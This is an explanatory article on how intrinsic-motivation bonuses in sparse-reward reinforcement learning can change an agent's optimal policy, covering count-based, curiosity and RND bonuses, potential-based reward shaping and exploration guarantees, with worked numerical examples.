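# How intrinsic motivation rewards can change the optimal policy in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

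## What is an intrinsic reward, and why add one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The people who set the task choose this reward, called the extrinsic or task reward. In a video game it is usually the score, and for a robot arm it might be how close the hand is to its target. Some tasks give reward so rarely that the agent can't start learning by trial and error. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this by adding an intrinsic reward, or bonus, which the agent computes for itself and receives for reaching states that are new, rare or surprising. Bonuses have helped agents reach states that random trial and error hardly ever reaches. They also change what the agent maximises, so the behaviour that collects the most total reward can differ from the behaviour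 that collects the most task reward.

### States, policies and values

At every time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a new state. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game. The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with distant ones counting for less:

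$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast future rewards lose weight. The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

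Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these terms with a column of five cells in which the agent can move up or down. The top and bottom cells both end the episode, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell, the goal. If the agent plays optimally with γ = 0.9, the cell just above the goal has value 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the cell above that 0.81. In the middle cell, moving down has a Q-value of 0.9, while moving up has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 because the agent must come back before it can reach the goal. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, which here is down in every cell. With γ = 0, the agent ignores future rewards, so it prefers one action over the other only in the cell next to the goal. With γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the return, so up and down tie in the middle cell.

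An agent has to learn Q-values from experience. One method described in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero and no reward has arrived yet, this target is also zero, so the update changes nothing. The estimates start to change when the agent receives its first reward, and later updates spread that reward's value back to earlier states.

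### Why random exploration fails when reward is sparse

An agent usually finds its first reward through ε-greedy exploration. With a small probability ε, say 0.1, it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. This works when a few random actions are enough to reach a reward, but it works badly when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only after a long sequence of specific actions.

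The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. The first reward comes from collecting a key in the first room. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, scored 0 on the game after 200 million frames of ε-greedy play.

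Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of reaching the key as a product of five probabilities, one for each of three ladders, one for the rope and one for the skull that patrols the floor. The product is tiny even though each probability may be reasonably high, and an agent acting uniformly at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In their simplified example, an agent walks along a cliff of N states. In each state, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end, or about a million when N = 20.

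An ε-greedy agent can do worse than a uniformly random one, because it usually takes whichever action its untrained estimates rank highest. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) notes that a DQN agent picks among 18 actions every four frames. With ε = 0.1, each action other than the highest-ranked one has a 1 in 180 chance of being chosen. If three consecutive decisions each require one specific action, and the estimates rank a wrong action highest each time, the agent has about a 1 in 5.8 million chance of choosing all three correctly.

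"Fails" is a matter of degree. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps, and that several learning algorithms without special exploration methods reliably reach about 2,500 points. Getting deep into the pyramid is harder because the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play, and finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors for an immediate reward.

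### Four ways to compute a bonus

In psychology, "intrinsic motivation" means doing something for its own sake, as when a student does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) apply this distinction to machines in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. An extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment, which the agent's past experience does not affect. An intrinsic reward comes from comparing pieces of information, such as a prediction and the outcome, regardless of what the observations mean.

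The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the count-based bonus is

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

so the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty in an estimate from N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which makes the bonus roughly a payment for what the agent does not yet know.

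Counting breaks down when the state is a screen image, because almost no image occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They start from a density model, which assigns each image a probability ρ(s) on the basis of the images so far. Let ρ′(s) be the probability the model would assign to the same image after seeing it once more. For real counts over n observations, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues require the same of an unknown count N̂ and an unknown total n̂, and solve the two equations:

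$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,(1-\rho'(s))}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}, \qquad b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(s)+0.01}}$$

Seeing an image raises the probability the model assigns to it much more when the image is new than when it is familiar. If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is 0.98, or about one earlier visit. If it rises from 1% to only 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. The 0.01 under the root keeps the bonus finite when the pseudo-count is zero. In a test on *Freeway*, a game about a chicken crossing a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew in line with the real count on average, though it stayed at a fraction of that count.

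Prediction error is another measure of novelty, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built their Intrinsic Curiosity Module on it. One network turns each image into a short list of features φ(s). An inverse model must then work out, from the features before and after a step, which action the agent took. This pushes the features to keep whatever the agent's actions can affect, and gives them no reason to keep, say, leaves moving in the wind. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂. The curiosity bonus is its error:

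$$b_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here the agent earns most where it cannot yet foresee what its own actions will do.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, drops the forward model. They set up a network f with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂ learns to copy the first one's output on the images the agent meets, and the bonus is the copying error:

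$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The copy is accurate on images like those it was trained on and poor on others, so a large error indicates something new. Randomness in the environment, such as static on a television screen, does not make the copying task unpredictable, because f always gives the same output for the same image.

### The mixed objective

Whichever bonus they choose, researchers multiply it by a bonus weight λ and add it to the task reward. The agent then maximises the mixed objective:

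$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \,(r_t + \lambda\, b_t)\right]$$

Setting λ = 0 gives J₀, the expected return from task reward alone. Little theory guides the choice of λ in practice. Bellemare and colleagues chose 0.05 for their DQN agent after a coarse search. The size of a prediction error differs between environments and changes during training, so Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary. λ can also shrink over time, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this in its definition.

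RND departs from the formula by estimating the value of the two rewards separately and adding the estimates, so each reward can have its own discount factor. The main comparisons use 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus. The sum of future bonuses also continues past "game over", on the argument that a novel state is worth finding even if it turns up in the next game. The sum of task rewards stops at "game over", because otherwise an agent could gain by repeatedly collecting an early reward, dying on purpose and starting again.

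### What the bonus remembers

A lifetime bonus keeps its counts throughout training, while a per-episode bonus restarts them each episode. This choice can determine whether the agent learns at all. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a series of rooms with lava for walls. The agents received a reward only at the exit, plus bonuses based on how often they had visited each map position. When every episode used the same map, agents with the lifetime bonus averaged a reward of 0.99, and those with the per-episode bonus averaged 0.83. When every episode had a new map, the averages were 0.00 with the lifetime bonus and 0.87 with the per-episode bonus. After enough episodes, the lifetime counts are high at every position on the grid, so the bonus is small even when the room at that position is new.

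The result reversed in a fixed maze of corridors with dead ends, where the lifetime bonus reached 0.96 and the per-episode bonus 0.10, though the per-episode figure varied widely over five runs. A per-episode bonus is as large on the thousandth walk down a dead end as on the first, so it gives the agent no incentive to try a new corridor. A lifetime bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the dead end, so the agent goes elsewhere.

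In both cases the bonus depends on more than the current transition (the state, the action and the next state). The standard definition of an optimal policy assumes that the reward, like the task reward, depends only on the transition. A count-based bonus violates this assumption because the same step through a door earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time. For a per-episode bonus, adding a record of everything the agent has visited in the episode to the state fixes this. For a lifetime bonus, the record would have to cover all of training. RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module store this history in the weights of their predicting networks, which change with every update.

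*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) classes count-based bonuses as non-stationary by definition. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the agent's whole decision problem as non-stationary, because the reward function changes while the agent is learning to maximise it. One could freeze the bonus at any moment and ask which policy is best for the mixed objective, but the best policy after one million steps may differ from the best policy after two million.

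### Early gains on Montezuma's Revenge

Bonuses became popular because of results on this one game. In 2016 most published agents scored close to zero on it. Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN agents with and without the pseudo-count bonus, and after 50 million frames the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the agent without it had seen two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run reached 6,600. The score also depended on a change they made to how the network learned from delayed rewards. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored much further, but its performance soon decayed.

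Two years later the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for a similar agent without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. It used nearly two billion frames, so comparing the 2016 and 2018 scores is not a fair test of the two bonuses. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, which still found more than half the rooms. The game suits bonuses unusually well because an agent needs keys to open doors and see new rooms, and the keys are worth points. Over the wider set of Atari games, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) found that bonuses gave little gain over ε-greedy.

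Go-Explore has since surpassed these scores. It first returns to a state it has already reached and then explores from there, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that it beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. The game is still used as a test. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a previously undocumented bug that lets an agent collect rewards indefinitely. An agent carrying a key jumps into a skull's platform, loses the key and collects a reward for it, then fetches the key again once it reappears and repeats the process.

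### Two different optima

Training with a bonus pushes the agent towards a policy that maximises J_λ, but researchers want a task-optimal policy, one that maximises J₀. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from a task-optimal one. Researchers usually train the agent on the task reward plus the bonus and then evaluate it on the task reward alone, as in *#Exploration* (2016), a study of count-based bonuses.

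## When does a bonus change the optimal policy?

A bonus does not reduce the task reward of the optimal policy if it adds the same amount to the return of every policy, favours the policies that earn the most task reward, or is too small to make a worse policy optimal. Otherwise, the policy that maximises the mixed objective earns less task reward than the best policy for the task.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small map that has task rewards at the top and a corridor along the bottom. At the start of training every location is new and pays a bonus, so the agent can increase its total reward by moving along the corridor, away from task rewards it could easily have found. A simpler example shows exactly how large a bonus must be to have this effect.

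### A goal or an endless walk

Suppose an agent stands k steps from a goal. Entering the goal pays a task reward R and ends the episode. The agent can also wander forever, which earns no task reward. Every step on either course pays the same bonus b, which here already includes the bonus weight λ. The two returns are

$$G_{\text{goal}} = b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k-1}R, \qquad G_{\text{wander}} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

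On the way to the goal the agent collects k bonuses, and on the last of those steps it also collects R. Subtracting one return from the other gives

$$G_{\text{wander}} - G_{\text{goal}} = \gamma^{k-1}\left(\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} - R\right)$$

The factor in front is always positive, so wandering wins whenever the bracket is positive, that is, when

$$b > \frac{R\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

The distance k does not affect which policy is better, because both earn the same rewards until the agent is next to the goal. There, the agent can either take R and give up all later bonuses, or forgo R and keep those bonuses, which are worth γb/(1−γ) at that point.

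With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0101, so a bonus of roughly 1% of the goal's reward is enough to change the optimal policy. If the goal is 20 steps away and b = 0.005, going to the goal returns 0.92 and wandering returns 0.50. With b = 0.02, going to the goal returns 1.19 and wandering returns 2.00, so an agent that maximises the mixed objective never collects the task reward. Delaying and then entering the goal is never the best choice, because the return for arriving on step m is b/(1−γ) + γ^(m−1) × (R − γb/(1−γ)), which is largest either for the earliest possible arrival or for none.

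A smaller bonus can change the optimal policy when the agent discounts future rewards less. The threshold is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.001 for γ = 0.999, and with no discounting, any positive bonus makes endless wandering better than reaching the goal. A time limit raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. For example, if the episode would continue for 100 steps after the agent could have reached the goal, the threshold for γ = 0.99 rises from 0.0101 to 0.0159.

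Distance to the goal starts to matter when the two courses give different bonuses. Suppose the agent knows the route to the goal so well that following it earns no bonus, while wandering earns b per step. Wandering then has the higher return when b exceeds (1−γ)γ^(k−1)R. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this threshold is 0.01 for a goal one step away, 0.0037 at 100 steps and 0.00007 at 500 steps. The sparse-reward tasks to which researchers add bonuses tend to have distant goals, so even a small bonus can change the optimal policy.

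If the bonus is a fixed function of the transition and the task has finitely many states and actions, a bonus with a small enough λ can only break ties among task-optimal policies. There are finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so there is a gap between the best task return and the next best, and λ is small enough when the total weighted bonus stays below this gap. But nobody knows the gap before solving the task, and it can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth only 0.0066 at the start. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) warns that lowering λ until the bad behaviour disappears is not guaranteed to work in general, and may also remove much of the benefit of the bonus.

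### Staying alive and ending early

A constant bonus doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends or always lasts the same number of steps, because every policy collects the same total bonus. It can change the optimal policy when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. A positive bonus on every step then encourages the agent to prolong the episode and delay reaching the goal, while a negative one encourages it to end the episode early. For example, if there is no discounting, each step gives a reward of −0.01 and reaching a goal 200 steps away gives 1, then walking to the goal returns −1. If the agent can instead end the episode by falling off a ledge after one step, that returns −0.01 and is the better policy.

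Researchers have studied this effect closely in imitation learning, where agents learn from an expert's demonstrations without a task reward. In the methods that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines, a classifier compares the agent's steps with the expert's, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that resemble the expert's. In one common version this reward is never negative. The paper works through an example with two ordinary states and a goal, in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the trained classifier, the reward is about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.477 for the step into the goal and almost nothing for a step back from 2 to 1.

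With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns an imitation reward of 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move earns 1.06. Shuttling between the two states forever earns about 15, so the agent maximizes its imitation reward by never completing the task. The direct route would beat even a single detour only if the reward for the first step were less than 0.0096.

Another common version of the reward is always negative, which makes agents end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this effect "termination bias" and its opposite "survival bias", and reports that rewards that can take either sign can overcome both. But Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents often learn to finish early even with such a reward, because it is mostly negative at first, when the classifier can easily tell an unskilled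 agent from the expert.

Sometimes the bias happens to suit the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as *Breakout*, in which the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. To measure curiosity rather than this effect, they trained their agents without the end-of-episode signal, so bonuses after a death counted towards the return, as they do in RND.

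In the goal-or-wander example, this change would make the goal win for any b if the bonus continued at the same rate in the next episode, because both courses would collect b/(1−γ). Real bonuses do not continue at the same rate. Burda and colleagues' agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. When two curiosity-driven agents played *Pong* against each other with no task reward, their rallies grew until they hit a limit of the game emulator and the screen began to cycle through random colours. The curiosity bonus favoured long rallies, even though a player has to end rallies to win.

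### The circling bicycle

The same problem appeared before curiosity bonuses were common, in ordinary reward shaping, where a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments the agent earned a reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

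*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, entering the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and there is no discounting. To guide the agent toward the goal, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. Each step to the right then gives 2 and each step to the left still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 every time it steps right and then back left. It can repeat this without limit, and enough repetitions give more than the 100 at the goal.

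The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent steps back. Klassen assigns the states the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right and gives the agent a bonus equal to the change in this number. A step right still adds 3 to the reward, but a step left now subtracts 3, so going right and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. (The online chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the result back to work by Porteus in 1975.) A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. An extra reward F is potential-based if it equals the discounted change in potential:

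$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, adding such an F to the task reward does not change the set of optimal policies. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that, whatever the agent does, it eventually reaches a single end state where no further reward is available.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof for γ < 1. Add up the discounted extra rewards over the first T steps:

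$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

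The same cancellation occurs in the Q-values. As Klassen explains, shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a. In the middle cell of the five-cell column, moving down has a Q-value of 0.9 and moving up has a Q-value of 0.729. If that cell has a potential of 0.5 and the two end cells have a potential of 0, the values become 0.4 and 0.229, so moving down is still better by 0.171. Since the identity holds for every policy, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

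Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it still affects how quickly the agent learns and whether it finds that policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with this kind of shaping learns exactly as it would without shaping if Φ(s) were added to its initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience corrects. Depending on its quality, this estimate can save or waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once.

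### What the converse covers

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment, with some task reward, in which adding it changes the optimal policy. Such a reward can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment. The constant bonus in the goal-or-wander example is not potential-based, because it stops at the goal, but with b = 0.005 the agent should still go straight to the goal.

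The original proof assumed that nothing is known about the environment, so any state might follow any other. This makes it a weak basis for advice about a robot or a maze, where the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues removed much of this limitation by proving the converse whenever the possible transitions have "distinguishing actions". This means that if two different states can follow the current one, there can be different actions that lead to each. For example, if a designer knows that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every such grid and every task reward.

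A designer who knows an environment completely can change its reward in more ways without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential-based shaping is only a part of them. In the five-cell column, for instance, a penalty for every move up is harmless, because the direct route never incurs it and every other route becomes worse. A bonus for every move down can do harm if it is large enough, because the agent can go up and down forever to collect it, as in the bicycle example. But a designer who wants to penalise only the bad moves must know which moves are bad, and that is what the agent is supposed to learn.

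The converse also concerns fixed extra rewards that a designer chooses without looking at the task reward. Doubling the task reward never changes the optimal policy, as Jenner and colleagues note for any positive scaling, but the converse doesn't cover this case because the amount added depends on the task reward.

### Why novelty bonuses lack this form

Potential differences around a loop sum to zero when there is no discounting, because the agent ends at the potential it started from. As Wiewiora puts it, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. In contrast, a count-based bonus of one over the square root of a count is always positive, and a curiosity bonus based on squared prediction error is never negative, so the agent can earn a bonus on every step of a loop. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the same explanation for the early failures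 of ordinary shaping, where an agent that is rewarded for reaching a state and not penalized for leaving it benefits from returning many times.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with potential −10 receives a potential-based reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. This reward for standing still does not change the optimal policy, because every infinite trajectory from that state earns the same discounted total of 10 from the shaping. Jenner and colleagues prove that an extra reward comes from a bounded potential exactly when all infinite trajectories from the same state collect the same discounted total of it.

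Novelty bonuses fail this test. Suppose two loops start from the same junction, and the agent has visited each state on the first loop 100 times and each state on the second 10,000 times. If these counts stayed fixed, the bonus would be 0.1 per step on the first loop and 0.01 on the second. With γ = 0.99, circling forever would earn a discounted total of 10 on the first loop and 1 on the second, so no potential can produce this bonus. Prediction-error bonuses fail in the same way wherever some states are harder to predict than others. A novelty bonus can steer the agent only if it differs between states in this way.

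In reality the counts keep rising, so the bonus fades, but it also moves even further from the form the theorem requires, which is one fixed number for each state. Forbes and colleagues find that almost all intrinsic rewards in the literature depend, like counts, on more than the current transition, so the 1999 theorem does not cover them as they stand. Both they and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the agent's history and use the extension to convert bonuses into a safe form.

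### The leftover term at the end of an episode

Even a potential-based reward can change the optimum if episodes end. The telescoping sum over an episode of N steps is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task the part with γ^N vanishes, but here it stays, and it depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ shows the consequence with two goals, each one step away from a state with potential 0:

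| | Task reward | Potential of the goal | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| Goal 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent should choose goal 2. With shaping, it earns more at goal 1 whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), which includes every discount factor in normal use.

Grześ first proposed paying no shaping reward on the final step. He later found that this fails because the states just before the two goals can have different potentials, so the same problem occurs one step earlier. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential of the last state to zero, whatever its usual value. The leftover term disappears, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. In the example, both goals now have potential 0, so the agent earns 0 at one and 100 at the other. If a time limit cuts an episode short, the state the agent is in at that point also gets a potential of zero. That state keeps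 its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

The goal-or-wander example is a case of this leftover term. If every state, including the goal, has potential −b/(1−γ), the shaping reward is exactly b on every step, which is the constant bonus. In an endless task, this bonus would not change the optimal policy. But when the episode ends at the goal, the term −γ^k b/(1−γ) remains. This term is a penalty for finishing, and it is larger the sooner the agent finishes.

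Grześ's fix sets the potential of the goal to zero. This raises the bonus for the final step from b to b/(1−γ), so on arrival the agent receives all the bonuses it would have collected by staying away. With b = 0.02, γ = 0.99 and a goal 20 steps away, the final bonus is 2 instead of 0.02. Going to the goal now returns 2.83 instead of 1.19, while wandering still returns 2.00. Going to the goal remains the better choice however large b is.

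## If the bonus fades, why does the harm not fade too?

Count-based bonuses can easily change the optimal policy for longer than the training run lasts. The standard defence is that this change is temporary, because as a lifetime bonus shrinks, the mixed objective approaches the task reward alone and the task-optimal policy becomes the best one again. This argument holds for small problems with a separate count for every state and unlimited training, but it puts no bound on how long that takes.

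### What theory guarantees

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Their agent records which rewards and next states follow each action. From these records it estimates the average rewards R̂ and the transition probabilities T̂, and then solves for the Q-values:

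$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q̃.

The bonus makes up for errors in the estimates. If λ is large enough, Q̃ is very likely never to fall below the true optimal Q-value. The agent then either follows a nearly optimal policy or has a fair chance of soon reaching an action it has rarely tried. The second case can't go on forever, because every such visit raises a count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is therefore within a chosen tolerance τ of the optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for |S| states and |A| actions the limit is

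$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\tau^3\,(1-\gamma)^6}$$

For 1,000 states, four actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 4 × 10²¹ steps. It is an upper limit for the hardest problems, so it is a poor estimate for a typical one. The theorem also doesn't restrict when the bad steps happen. An agent may act well for a long time, then reach an unfamiliar region and start making mistakes again.

The tolerance is an absolute amount, which makes the guarantee weak when reward is sparse. With τ = 0.1, an agent that never pursues a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away counts as nearly optimal, because discounting makes that reward worth 0.0066 at the start. Excluding such an agent requires a τ below 0.0066, which raises the limit about 3,500-fold.

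Even in the proof, the bonus never reaches zero. Strehl and Littman stop each count at a cap m, so the bonus stays at λ/√m from then on. They choose m large enough that these leftover bonuses use up at most a quarter of the tolerance. The weight they need is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|m}{\delta}}$$

With the same numbers and δ = 0.1, λ is at least 238 whatever the cap, although no task reward exceeds 1. Bellemare and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 on Atari games, and the guarantee doesn't cover agents with weights that small.

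### How slowly the bonus must fade

A bonus that faded faster would do less lasting damage, but *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proves that it can't have the same guarantee. If the bonus is at most λ/N^p, where N is the visit count and p is some number greater than 1/2, there is a problem on which the agent, with probability above 0.15, stays below the optimum by at least a fixed amount for an unlimited number of steps. So 1/√N is the fastest fade of this form that the guarantee allows. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by William Whitney and colleagues, gives the condition as fading more slowly than 1/N. That is too loose, because a bonus of 1/N^0.75 meets the condition but lacks the guarantee.

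The proof uses a choice between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The other always pays slightly less than 3/4, and the agent knows this. Suppose the safe machine pays 0.7 and the bonus for the risky one is 1/N after N plays. After 22 plays of the risky machine, there is a 16% chance that it has paid out 14 times or fewer. The agent's estimate is then at most 0.64, or 0.68 with the bonus, so the agent switches to the safe machine. It never switches back, because it no longer collects the data that would correct its estimate.

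With a bonus of 1/√N, the same 14 wins give 0.64 + 0.21 = 0.85, and the agent keeps playing the better machine. At this point it would switch only if it had won 10 times or fewer, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. The error of an average over N samples also shrinks as 1/√N, so a bonus that fades faster eventually becomes smaller than the error it is meant to offset.

Kolter and Ng still found the faster-fading bonus useful. They proved that an agent with a bonus of λ/(1 + N) soon performs almost as well as an ideal Bayesian agent, which starts from prior beliefs and maximises its expected reward over a limited horizon. The Bayesian agent itself may never find the optimal policy, because it stops exploring once new knowledge would no longer increase its expected reward within the horizon. On a chain of five states, agents with the faster-fading bonus earned more reward, on average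 over 500 runs, than agents with the square-root bonus. Both bonuses worked best with a weight of 2.5, although the theorem for the faster-fading bonus requires a weight of 72.

### How long the wait is

In the goal-or-wander example, with a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.99, wandering beats going to the goal whenever the bonus per step exceeds 0.0101. A bonus of λ/√N falls below this threshold once

$$N > \left(\frac{\lambda\gamma}{R\,(1-\gamma)}\right)^2 = (99\lambda)^2$$

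At λ = 0.1, each state needs about 98 visits before wandering is no longer worthwhile. At λ = 1, it needs about 9,800. If the agent spreads its visits evenly over 1,000 states, that takes about 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 9.8 million at λ = 1, so increasing the weight tenfold makes it take a hundred times as long.

This estimate is rough because it treats the current bonus as constant. The bonus keeps falling while the agent explores, so an agent that accounted for this would turn to the goal somewhat earlier. Uneven visits make it turn later, because states that are hard to reach keep a high bonus for longer.

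The wait is much longer under other assumptions. If γ is 0.999, each state needs about 100 times as many visits. If the route to a goal 100 steps away is so familiar that it earns no bonus, the threshold drops to 0.0037. At λ = 1, each state off the route then needs about 73,000 visits. Learning from screen images can add further delay, because pseudo-counts can grow more slowly than real counts, as they did on *Freeway*.

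With a bonus of λ/N, the wait at λ = 1 would be only 99 visits per state instead of 9,800. But a bonus that fades this quickly can leave the agent at the wrong slot machine permanently. The slower fade protects the agent from giving up too early, and it also keeps the agent wandering for longer.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, found both problems in experiments on two small tasks. They varied how much each visit adds to the count, from 0.01 to 100. Bonuses that faded slowly disrupted training, and bonuses that vanished quickly encouraged too little exploration. The size of the increment mattered most in the task where exploring conflicts with earning reward. These experiments did not test different powers of N, because adding c to the count on each visit turns 1/√N into 1/√(cN), which is equivalent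 to dividing the bonus weight by √c.

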